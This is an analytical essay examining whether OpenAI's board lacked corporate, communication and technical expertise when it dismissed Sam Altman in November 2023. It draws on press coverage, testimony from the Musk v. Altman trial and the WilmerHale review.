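# Did OpenAI's board lack the expertise to act on its concerns in November 2023?

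## The board that dismissed Sam Altman: its duties, members and empty seats

OpenAI is the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In 2023 a charity controlled it, and the charity's directors could dismiss the company's chief executive. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, giving a brief and general reason. Within five days they had to take him back, and three of the four lost their seats.

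Many people concluded that the directors had lacked the expertise the situation required. Metz, Mickle and Isaac of The New York Times wrote that the decision had exposed them to "tough questions about their qualifications". Others blame the information Altman withheld from the board, or the leverage of the staff and investors who wanted him back. Weighing these explanations requires knowing what the directors' job was, who held it in November 2023, and who had left earlier that year.

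### A charity in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever, the engineer Greg Brockman and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. *OpenAI's alignment problem*, which the journalist Casey Newton wrote for Platformer during the crisis, reports that they had also considered a government project and an ordinary startup. They saw no feasible way to start the first, and they thought the second would put a superintelligent system in the hands of a single for-profit company. *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain's protest against OpenAI's later restructuring, points out that the charity's founding articles rule out private gain and give its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work.

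Donations did not cover the computing power this needed. In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money but was controlled by the charity's board (OpenAI, 2019). Returns for investors and staff were capped, at 100 times the stake for the first round, so someone who put in $10 million then could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap belonged to the charity. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even if their own stake suffered. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts.

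The directors therefore owed their duty to OpenAI's mission. OpenAI's website described it as a duty to "humanity, not OpenAI investors", as quoted by Metz and colleagues. The company's operating agreement placed the mission above any obligation to make a profit, as Not For Private Gain noted in a follow-up letter. Within hours of the dismissal, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors on a video call that they were endangering the company and so violating their responsibilities. Helen Toner, one of the four, answered that even the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Her argument had some support in the website's wording and the operating agreement. Newton objects that the directors also had to be good stewards of OpenAI as an institution, and that they "failed entirely" at this. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the company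 was the charity's main means of pursuing its mission. The directors could rightly sacrifice the company for a good enough reason, but they still had reason to avoid losing it by accident.

The board had almost complete formal power over the chief executive. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no seat, according to OPB's *How OpenAI’s origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023), so the largest investor had no vote on a dismissal. Altman liked to present the board's power as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) sets that remark beside the philosopher Toby Ord's verdict: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." The directors were unpaid volunteers, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions*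 (2023) notes. The company they supervised depended on Microsoft's money and on some 770 employees who were free to leave.

In October 2025, the charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### The events of 17 to 22 November 2023

The four directors voted on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a short digest of the reporter Keach Hagey's account. Metz and colleagues, Platformer and Fortune (2023) covered the days that followed:

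- Friday 17 November: Sutskever reads Altman a statement of dismissal on a video call. The board announces that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It also removes Brockman as chairman, and he resigns as president. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive.
- Saturday 18 November: Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, tells staff in a memo that the decision did not respond to malfeasance or to the company's financial or safety practices.
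- Sunday 19 November: Talks on Altman's return stick on the makeup of the board. The directors appoint Emmett Shear, former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch, in Murati's place.
- Monday 20 November: Sutskever posts at 5.15 a.m. that he regrets his part. Microsoft offers Altman and Brockman a research division of their own. By mid-afternoon more than 95 per cent of staff have signed a letter threatening to quit.
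- Tuesday 21 to Wednesday 22 November: Late on Tuesday in San Francisco, already Wednesday in New York, Altman regains his post. Sutskever, Toner and Tasha McCauley leave the board. Adam D'Angelo stays, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers join him.

### The six directors

Three of the six directors worked for OpenAI. Altman had sat on the board since the founding and had previously run Y Combinator, a firm that trains and funds startups. He was the company's public face and spent much of 2023 touring the world to talk to governments about AI. *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times story that the Star-Advertiser reprinted, describes him as "a tech leader with little engineering training". Brockman, the chairman, had trained on the job. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* recounts that he left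 college in 2010 for the payments company Stripe, became its chief technology officer, and held the same post at OpenAI after co-founding it. Sutskever, the chief scientist, came from Google Brain, Google's AI research group, after doing research at Stanford. Bloomberg reported that he formed a team in July 2023 to bring future superintelligent systems under control.

The other three were independent directors, who did not work for the company. Much of what the public learned about them came from John Loeber, who went through tax filings and archived web pages the day after the dismissal. Loeber wrote in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* that D'Angelo had been Facebook's chief technology officer, ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and had joined the board in April 2018. McCauley was on the board by the end of that year, but Loeber found no record of how she got there. She had been chief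 executive of GeoSim Systems, according to The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023). TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of Hagey's reporting, adds that she sat on the UK board of Effective Ventures, a charity group in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good per dollar given.

Toner joined the board in September 2021. She had earlier worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre. She told the court in 2026 that the largest part of her work there is on catastrophic risks from AI, according to Local News Matters. Robison (2023) described her in Fortune as a 31-year-old academic from Australia and one of the board's "lesser-known members".

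A blank in the table means that these career accounts document nothing under that heading. The director may still have known something about it.

| Director | Senior corporate or board experience | Law or crisis management | Technical expertise | Safety or policy expertise | Public communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Ran Y Combinator; OpenAI chief executive; director since 2015 | | | | Public face of OpenAI; world tour in 2023 |
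| Greg Brockman | Technology chief at Stripe; OpenAI president and board chairman | | Technology chief at OpenAI | | |
| Ilya Sutskever | Director by 2017 | | OpenAI chief scientist; Google Brain; Stanford | Formed OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI | |
| Adam D'Angelo | Quora chief executive; director since 2018 | | Technology chief at Facebook; developed Poe, an AI chat platform | | |
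| Tasha McCauley | GeoSim Systems chief executive; Effective Ventures UK board; director by 2018 | | | Advisory board of the Center for the Governance of AI | |
| Helen Toner | Director since 2021 | | | Georgetown policy centre; Open Philanthropy; same advisory board as McCauley | Published policy research |

This list contradicts some of the harsher criticism of the board. Two of the four who voted for the dismissal had run companies, and one of them was still doing so. A third, Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist. D'Angelo's entry under technical expertise is more generous than the others, because running software engineering at Facebook or building a product on top of AI models is quite different from training and testing them. None of the independent directors had a documented record of building large models.

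No director has an entry in the law and crisis column. Directors can hire that kind of help, so the gap need not have made the board fail, but someone had to know when to call for help and what to ask. Of the directors, Altman, whom the others were about to dismiss, had by far the most practice in public persuasion.

Loeber's complaint was about the board's independence. D'Angelo's Poe partly relied on OpenAI and partly competed with it. Toner and McCauley both sat on the six-person advisory board of the same AI governance organisation, which Loeber thought made their votes too predictable. These are fair concerns, but a director can lack either independence or expertise without lacking the other, and the two problems have different remedies.

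### Three departures, no replacements

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman was the first to leave. He was a co-founder of LinkedIn, a partner in a venture capital firm and a member of Microsoft's board. His LinkedIn profile dates his departure to January, though the press reported it only in March. He said he wanted to avoid conflicts with his investments, but a reader's note under Loeber's timeline cites a Semafor report that Altman, the chief executive, had forced him out.

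Shivon Zilis resigned on 23 March. She had worked in venture capital, specialising in AI, and then for Musk at Tesla, SpaceX and his brain-implant company Neuralink. Loeber could find no reason for her resignation, but Brockman testified at the trial that she left when Musk launched his own AI effort, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Some directors had tried to remove her in July 2022, when the press was about to reveal that Musk was the father of her twins. Brockman said that he and Altman persuaded them to let her stay.

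Will Hurd, a former CIA officer and Republican congressman from Texas, resigned from the board on 13 July to run for president. He dropped out of the race in October, a month before the dismissal.

Hoffman, Hurd and Zilis took with them much of the experience missing from the table. Hoffman was an investor himself and had direct access to OpenAI's biggest investor. Hurd had worked in intelligence and held public office, so he was the most likely of the nine directors to have seen a crisis handled in public. Zilis had operating experience and had followed the AI industry for years. But Hoffman and Zilis also had the conflicts of interest that pushed them out, his from his investments and hers from her ties to Musk. People who know the AI business well tend to have interests in it, which was a recurring problem for OpenAI.

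The remaining directors could not agree on successors. Citing two people familiar with the deliberations, Metz and colleagues reported that the board vetted four candidates for one position and chose none, and that the stalemate hardened the divide separating Altman and Brockman from the other directors. According to TBPN Digest's summary of Hagey's reporting, Toner and McCauley were frustrated that they lacked the technical depth to judge how risky OpenAI's models were, and wanted an AI safety expert on the board. The directors reportedly deadlocked for a year over which expert to appoint, with Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocking candidates.

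One of the candidates they blocked was Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. *Ajeya Cotra*, her profile at Redwood Research, where she is a board member, lists a degree in electrical engineering and computer science from Berkeley, work on estimating when transformative AI might arrive, and experience leading Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for technical research on catastrophic AI risk. This technical safety expertise was close to what the two directors said they were missing. She was also a third person with ties to Open Philanthropy or its circle, which gave Altman's side an argument against her unrelated to her competence. Bret Taylor had also been mentioned at some earlier point, and McCauley said in a deposition that she had worried about his deference to Altman. The rest of the four have not been publicly named.

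The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced that week, argued that the directors fought so long over one seat because each appointment decided who controlled the board. After July the six directors were nominally split evenly between three employees and three independents, so adding or removing one would break the tie. If Altman had succeeded in his October attempt to push Toner out over a research paper, he could have expected a majority of three to two, enough to choose her successor and then the next director.

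In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi counts five of the original nine directors as loyal to Altman, not including Sutskever, and thinks it was an astonishing blunder to let three of them leave without lining up replacements. With Sutskever included, Altman's camp still led by five to three after Hoffman left and by four to three after Zilis did. It lost its majority only when Hurd left in July, so the vote count explains the deadlock in the autumn better than in the spring. If the deadlock really lasted a year, it began while Altman should have had the votes to end it. Either the directors were looking for consensus, or his support was weaker than outsiders assumed.

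There is some evidence for soft support. Sutskever eventually changed sides. Zilis testified that several incidents during her time on the board had made her doubt Altman's candour. One was a proposed energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. Local News Matters reports that both men disclosed the interest and did not vote, but that she still found the proposal "super out of left field". Zilis's closeness to Musk is a reason to treat her testimony cautiously, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

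If one of the three directors who left had stayed and sided with Altman, the board could still have dismissed him by four votes to three. A tie would have required two more directors on his side. Loeber's view that the dismissal would have been less likely had even one of the three stayed is therefore too strong if only votes are counted. But one experienced colleague might have changed the outcome by asking how the board planned to explain its decision on Friday afternoon.

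### What the critics meant by expertise

"The board lacked expertise" runs together at least three complaints, and evidence for one does little for the others.

The corporate complaint is that the directors lacked the board experience to know how to investigate a chief executive, when to bring in lawyers, whom to line up as a successor, and what to tell an investor that had committed $13 billion. Zvi, who believes that Altman deserved to be fired, concedes that the directors were "bad at corporate politics". This complaint concerns only how the board removed Altman, so it could be valid even if the board was right to remove him.

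The complaint that the board communicated poorly starts with the Friday afternoon when it dismissed Altman. Newton wrote that the directors' silence made Altman "the protagonist and hero of this story". He also doubted that better communication would have saved the directors, because Altman was popular with employees and most of them had come to see the nonprofit as an afterthought. Explaining a decision well helps only if the audience is open to persuasion, so assessing this complaint also means considering why staff and investors wanted Altman back.

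The directors themselves were the first to complain about the board's technical expertise. Knowing how engineers build, train and test a model differs from knowing how a model could cause harm and how to assess that risk. Toner had the second kind of knowledge by profession but no documented claim to the first, while Sutskever had a claim to both. Neither kind is much use to a director who does not get the facts. Fortune (2024) reported a 2024 interview in which Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty towards the board. To outsiders, a director whom an executive misleads can look just like one who does not understand the subject.

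### *Musk v. Altman* as a source

For two years, most of what the public knew about these matters came from unnamed sources and a few interviews. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission he had funded, and sought up to $134 billion in damages, according to GeekWire. His lawsuit led to sworn depositions in 2025, the release of many internal messages, and a three-week trial in Oakland in April and May 2026.

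Musk's lawyers called Musk, Brockman, Zilis and the head of Musk's family office as witnesses. They also played Toner's video deposition and engaged David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to give an expert opinion on OpenAI's duties as a nonprofit. Fortune (2026) reported that jurors heard from McCauley too. OpenAI's side called Altman, outside experts on governance and accounting, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had joined the board in 2024. In his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed to Musk's lawyer Steven Molo that he had sent a 52-page memo about Altman to the independent directors only (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

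Hardly any of them was disinterested. Musk owned a rival AI company. Zilis has four children with him. Molo said Brockman's stake in OpenAI could be worth more than $30 billion, and Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee who testified about the company's early years, valued his own at over $50 million. Kolter sat on the board of the company he was defending. Nothing that came out in court showed Toner or McCauley to have a comparable fortune at stake, but they were explaining the most criticised decision of their careers.

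The lawyers' aims also shaped the record. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's team used the testimony of Toner, Sutskever and Murati to attack Altman's credibility. The team therefore had much more reason to ask what Altman had told the directors than whether the directors had prepared well. Messages and memos from 2023 deserve more weight here than recollections from 2025, and admissions against the speaker's own interest deserve more than either side's claims to have acted in good faith.

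On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, WMOT (2026) reported, and Musk said he would appeal. The judge gave the appeal little encouragement, saying that the time limit was a question of fact and that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026).

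Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that the jurors never reached the merits, so the verdict did not settle whether the 2023 board acted rightly or whether Altman had misled the directors. Even a ruling on the merits would not have settled whether the directors were competent, because Musk's claims concerned what Altman and Brockman had done with a charity's assets.

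## Corporate experience: how the dismissal was prepared

Ilya Sutskever had considered removing Sam Altman for at least a year before the board voted in November 2023. He told the jury in May 2026 that he had spent about that long gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Yet in his October 2025 deposition he called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience. He had spent much of the year before the dismissal waiting for enough votes, and the directors seem to have used little of the remaining time to test the accusations.

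### The first conversations

Late in the deposition, Sutskever told Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, that he had waited because he wanted a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Removal had not seemed feasible to him until then, so he objected to the word "planning". Departures from the board in 2023 gave him the majority he wanted, the last of them about four months before the vote.

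Helen Toner traced the decision to a conversation in which Sutskever confided his worries about Altman. In testimony reported by Fortune, she said the directors came to speak of "a pattern of behavior". Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, report that she also described problems with "honesty and candor" and said no single act had led to the dismissal.

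Sutskever said he had dealt "not too frequently" in 2023 with Toner and Tasha McCauley, the two directors from outside the industry. He saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings, and he believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. Directors who visit a company only for meetings depend on insiders to tell them what goes on there. The insider who came forward was Sutskever, a founder with grievances against the other two founders on the board.

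INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, an essay the business school published soon after Altman's return, argues that good directors do not take sides when founders fall out. They press the founders to reconcile and, if that fails, to leave the board. By this standard, the independent directors went wrong at once by joining one founder against two. But the rule only partly fits this case. It makes sense when founders disagree about strategy or dislike each other. Here, Sutskever was alleging that the chief executive lied, and directors who hear that have to find out whether it is true.

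Sutskever was also an unreliable ally. In October 2023 Toner published the research paper that Altman tried to use to push her off the board. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He discussed her departure with Altman and, "at least at one point", supported it, though he may have been keeping up appearances with a man he hoped to remove. Either way, the other three directors were about to risk their positions by relying on a colleague who had recently been willing to see one of them go. He changed sides again three days after the dismissal became public.

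### The memo and its sources

The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He thought the request had most likely come from Adam D'Angelo, who wanted to know whether he had screenshots, but it might have come from all three. In response, he wrote the 52-page memo and sent it only to them, using a disappearing email because he feared a leak. On the memo's first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He believed the right response was to dismiss Altman. He also wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman.

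The request was sensible, since directors who receive a serious complaint should want to see it in writing, with supporting documents. In a proper inquiry, someone with no stake in the dispute would then examine the claims and talk to the people they concern, including the accused. The replacement board later commissioned such an inquiry from the law firm WilmerHale, which, according to OpenAI, conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The 2023 directors instead had a memo by a colleague who was the accuser, the investigator and one of the four people who would vote.

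Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Eddy went through the memo with him and asked for the sources of particular claims. One claim concerned the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to review certain models before release.

| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Who else could have confirmed or denied it |
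|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap | Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer |
| Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
| Altman lied to Murati about Jason Kwon's opinion on the DSB | Murati's screenshots | Kwon, whom the memo described as general counsel |
| Altman set Daniela Amodei against Murati | Murati | Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI |
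| Altman subtly retaliated after Murati gave him feedback | Material from Murati, including her review of Altman | Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |
| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever himself | Pachocki |

Sutskever had not asked Lightcap, Brockman, Kwon or Yoon about the claims. When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

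The DSB claim shows the risk of relying on second-hand information. It concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the GPT-4 language model. Sutskever could not say whether the model had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, though at the time he had thought he did. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and he now regarded second-hand information as a reason to investigate further.

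In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors might do that by talking to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and he named a third, Peter Welinder, as a witness. He did not know whether anyone had approached McGrew or Ryder. To his knowledge, nobody on the board had spoken to Welinder, and he recalled no discussion among the directors about interviewing any of the people named. He could not have known everything the three independent directors did without him, so his account is weaker evidence about them than about him. It would still be odd for them to have held a round of interviews based on his memo without telling him.

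The directors did talk to Murati, and Toner testified that those conversations were a significant factor in the decision (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, The Verge). So they heard from the main source directly, which is more than Sutskever's testimony alone would suggest, but the conversations did not give them a second source.

The accusations could still be true. Murati had listed her complaints in a document dated 30 September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal and too early to have been written to support the November 2023 vote. She had apparently shared it with Altman. She complained that constant panic about projects and people "generates chaos and churn", and that she kept learning of his concerns from others. In her deposition for *Musk v. Altman* she stood by her criticisms, which she called "completely management related".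 According to Robertson and colleagues, she also testified that Altman had set executives against one another and that the problems continued after his return.

The claims about Altman's management therefore had reasonable support. The weakest were the two about how Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs. Murati had heard the story of Altman's departure from Y Combinator from Lightcap, so it reached the directors at third hand, and they could have checked it by calling the company. Another complaint was hardly about dishonesty. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela, had set conditions that included running all of OpenAI's research and having Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor refusing them, although he thought the conditions unfair. An experienced lawyer would probably have cut or verified such items, if only because each one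 gave the other side something easy to attack, as Eddy did two years later.

### Lawyers, an interim chief and the vote

The directors had professional help. WilmerHale interviewed advisers to the old board, and that board was accused in testimony at the 2026 trial of following bad legal advice. The governance experts who spoke to Atkins (2026) for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* thought poor governance was a more likely explanation than poor lawyers.

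The experts' argument is stronger. Lawyers can tell a board whether it has the power to dismiss a chief executive, and WilmerHale later agreed that this board did. But the dismissal failed because employees and investors would not accept it, not because a court struck it down. A lawyer can be right that a board owes nobody notice or reasons, and the board can still be unwise to give none. Part of board experience is recognising which questions the lawyers have not answered. If these lawyers recommended speed or silence without warning of the consequences, they share the blame, but the directors still had to judge the advice and decide whether to follow it. Directors who had been through a dismissal before would have been better able to notice that the warning was missing.

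The directors also had to decide who would run the company. MacLellan (2023) writes in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, which Fortune published three days after the dismissal, that any board that replaces a chief executive aims for an orderly transition. On 16 November the four directors signed a single document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. She was a natural choice in some respects, because she ran much of the company's technical work, the staff knew her, and she shared many of the directors' complaints.

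Murati was also the directors' most important witness, which made her a risky choice for interim CEO. If her role in the dismissal became known, employees could suspect her of supplying the case against Altman to take his job. If it stayed secret, the directors lost the one senior executive who could tell the staff from experience why they had acted. They do not seem to have agreed with her whether to disclose it. According to Toner's testimony, Murati said she did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, while Toner thought Murati had to do that herself. Toner called her "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and said she had been waiting to see how the wind would blow when "she was the wind". Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter against the board.

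Toner meant this as criticism of Murati, but it also reflects badly on the board. The plan depended on one person's public endorsement, and the directors went ahead without making sure they had it. A board with more practice in replacing executives would have asked Murati beforehand what she was prepared to say and do.

Murati sees her own conduct differently. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said that she had acted quickly once she realised that the decision could break up the company, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). In her deposition she said that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She had good reason to justify a change of sides that had embarrassed her former allies. Still, she agreed with much of the case against Altman and had supplied most of the documents for it, and the directors failed to convince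 even her that they had handled the dismissal properly.

Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the dismissal, probably the Saturday, the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended. By the end of Sunday the board had chosen Emmett Shear. Directors do not normally consider a merger with a direct competitor over a weekend, with the company's largest investor already angry, although boards do sometimes have to improvise when a succession goes wrong. The talks suggest that the directors had no plan for what to do if Murati did not work out.

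The board voted without its chairman, Brockman, who learned of the vote only afterwards. This astonished Evan Epstein, who teaches corporate governance at UC Law San Francisco. "Wait a minute, the chairman didn't know?" he said to MacLellan. It would be very unusual at an ordinary company, but OpenAI's chairman was also its president, a close ally of Altman and the subject of Sutskever's other memo, so telling him would have amounted to telling Altman. Companies usually guard against this problem with an independent chairman, or with a lead independent director who can convene the outside directors without the executives. Having an executive as chairman had been a weakness of OpenAI's board long before November 2023, and the founders and independent directors had all tolerated it.

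The directors did not consult the investors either. MacLellan accepts that they had no obligation to. But Epstein thought the surprise of Microsoft's chief executive and the largest investment firms showed "how little governance this thing has". He conflated the investors' wishes with their likely reaction. The board could lawfully ignore their wishes, and there were good reasons for designing it that way, but it was risky to ignore how they would react, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money.

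### How far to trust Sutskever's verdict

Eddy asked Sutskever whether he thought the process leading to the removal had been correct. He said it was rushed. When she asked why, he answered that "the board was inexperienced", and when she asked in what, he said, "In board matters."

This warrants caution. Eddy was acting for OpenAI, which had taken Altman back and stood to benefit if the directors looked like amateurs. She next asked how often Toner and McCauley came to the office, where they lived and how well they knew the company's operations. When she asked whether Sutskever had regarded them as experts in AI safety, his lawyer objected and he never answered. Sutskever also had a financial stake in OpenAI. His lawyer would not let him say how much it was worth in the deposition, but at the trial he valued it at about $7 billion. He also thought that OpenAI was probably paying his legal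 fees.

On the other hand, Eddy asked an open question, and he chose the word "inexperienced" himself. The same day, he also confirmed that he had accused Altman of habitual lying, which a witness who only wanted to please OpenAI would not do. He had been a director since 2017 at the latest, longer than any of the three independents, so the criticism covers him too unless he meant to exempt himself.

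His criticism, however, was limited to directors' work. He did not say that his colleagues failed to understand the technology or the company. He thought Toner and McCauley had "some familiarity" with OpenAI's operations but found it hard to judge. He also did not distinguish between them and D'Angelo, who was running his own company at the time.

Sutskever's answers about the memo are better evidence than the label "rushed". Witnesses may call a process rushed for many reasons, but few would invent an admission that they had never thought to check an accusation with the person concerned. Sutskever made this omission because he had no practice in investigating a colleague, not because he lacked intelligence or technical knowledge; he was one of the most accomplished AI researchers in the world. The people who received his memo either did not notice the omission or did not insist on correcting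 it.

### What governance specialists said in 2023

The first governance critics had none of this evidence. MacLellan wrote while the outcome was still open, and the INSEAD essay acknowledges that it was too early for detailed analysis because reliable data was lacking. These critics judged the preparation mostly by what came after it. Their criticisms also mix the directors' experience with the size and design of the board, so adding experienced people would not have fixed all the faults they found.

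MacLellan described the board as "fairly small and inexperienced" and short of "heavy hitters" since people such as Reid Hoffman left. She cited Laurie Yoler, a venture capitalist who has sat on the boards of more than 25 Silicon Valley companies. Yoler's list of what any board should be able to handle included large business partners, employee problems, conflicts of interest and the relationship between directors and chief executive. None of these requires specialist knowledge of the product. All four came up within a single weekend, so the list fairly describes what went wrong. The INSEAD specialists also found the directors' experience limited, and thought the board needed more people who understood a company like Microsoft and could manage the relationship with it.

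Yoler's remedy, however, was a larger board with a broader mix of backgrounds. Size matters here as well as background, because a board of nine is more likely than a smaller one to include someone who has dismissed a chief executive before. The INSEAD specialists noted that the board had lost three members and seemed unable to replace them, but the independent directors were not solely responsible, given reports that Altman and Brockman had repeatedly blocked candidates.

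The structural criticism goes further but places less blame on the directors. In INSEAD's account, the board was "set up to fail", probably by the three founders who sat on it. They had put a company inside a charity and given both the same board, mission and duties. They were also drifting apart, and they had left the directors a charter that committed OpenAI to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first. The essay proposed giving the company its own mission and a separate board, perhaps with some shared members. The INSEAD specialists argued that no six people could have the range of views and competence to decide how fast such a technology should develop for the benefit of all humanity.

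The INSEAD specialists were partly wrong to write that the independent directors had signed up to oversee a simple nonprofit and later found themselves with a hybrid. That is true of D'Angelo and McCauley, who joined in 2018, but Toner joined more than two years after OpenAI created its capped-profit company, so she knew what kind of organisation it was. Specialists also disagreed about whether the structure was unworkable. Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University's business school told MacLellan that the nonprofit form had been sensible for OpenAI's original strategy, and that the pressure to make money from the technology may have been too great.

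The structure helps explain why the investors were surprised and had so little reason to defend the board, but not why nobody telephoned the people named in the memo, which any director could have done under any structure. A separate company board might even have made matters worse for the nonprofit's directors by putting another group between them and the executives they were supposed to watch.

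Jo-Ellen Pozner of Santa Clara University told MacLellan that the board may have been right to dismiss Altman but had undermined its own goals by doing it badly. If the directors wanted to protect OpenAI's mission, they had put it at risk by losing control of the company.

### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. The committee consisted of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence, though he had been too far removed from the review to judge its integrity. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024.

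WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" when it dismissed Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, understood the second part to mean that the board should not have fired him, but it means only that the board did not have to. Most dismissals of chief executives are likewise permitted but not required, and WilmerHale left open whether this one was a good decision.

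They were more critical of how the directors had carried out the dismissal. The board had acted on "an abridged timeframe", had given key stakeholders no advance notice, and had neither made a full inquiry nor let Altman respond to its concerns. OpenAI published no evidence for these findings and had an obvious interest in them. But Sutskever's deposition supports the most important one, the lack of a full inquiry, because he described from memory what such an inquiry would have covered.

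WilmerHale also found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever likewise testified that he had expected the employees not to "feel strongly either way". This may be the most damaging finding about the board's experience, because a board can defend a shortcut it took knowingly and for a reason, whereas these directors misjudged what would happen when they removed the founder and public face of a company whose staff could leave whenever they liked.

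Two of the findings were more favourable to the directors. The lawyers concluded that the board's statement of 17 November, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, accurately described its reasons for dismissing him. They also found that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down.

According to the summary, WilmerHale also found that worries about safety, security or the speed of development did not prompt the decision, and neither did the company's finances or anything it had told investors, customers or partners. But safety did come up in the memo, which had a section on the DSB, and Field lists the company's safety processes among the subjects on which Altman had allegedly misled people. The directors treated such episodes as evidence about whether they could trust him, and the lawyers classified them the same way.

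OpenAI's summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust, as Gerut noticed at the time, and no fuller account followed. The journalist Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker, said in an interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, that he had confirmed this was because WilmerHale delivered its findings orally and nobody wrote a report. He said that legal experts he spoke to found this extraordinary and that many people inside OpenAI were shocked. Farrow compared it with the firm's work on Enron and WorldCom, which led to published reports of hundreds of pages. Shivon Zilis, the former director, told the court that the public had never learned from the firm what really happened, and that this troubled her more than anything else in the affair. She had left the board eight months before the dismissal, so her complaint is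 evidence of how the silence looked to an informed outsider, but little evidence of what the lawyers found.

There is a reasonable case for an oral report. Opponents in a lawsuit can try to obtain a written one, and Musk sued OpenAI in the same year. Witnesses may also speak more freely if they don't expect their words to appear in print. Enron and WorldCom are imperfect comparisons, because both were listed companies that collapsed after accounting frauds, and their shareholders, creditors and regulators needed an explanation. OpenAI was privately held and still in business. Its special committee received several briefings, and WilmerHale had done substantial work.

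These arguments justify keeping some of the material confidential, but they do not explain why OpenAI could not publish a longer statement of reasons with names and privileged details removed. The charity existed to benefit humanity, and its board was asking the public to accept that it had been right to reinstate a chief executive whom the previous board had accused of lacking candour. A director who joined later would also have no report to read and would have to rely on what Taylor and Summers remembered or chose to pass on.

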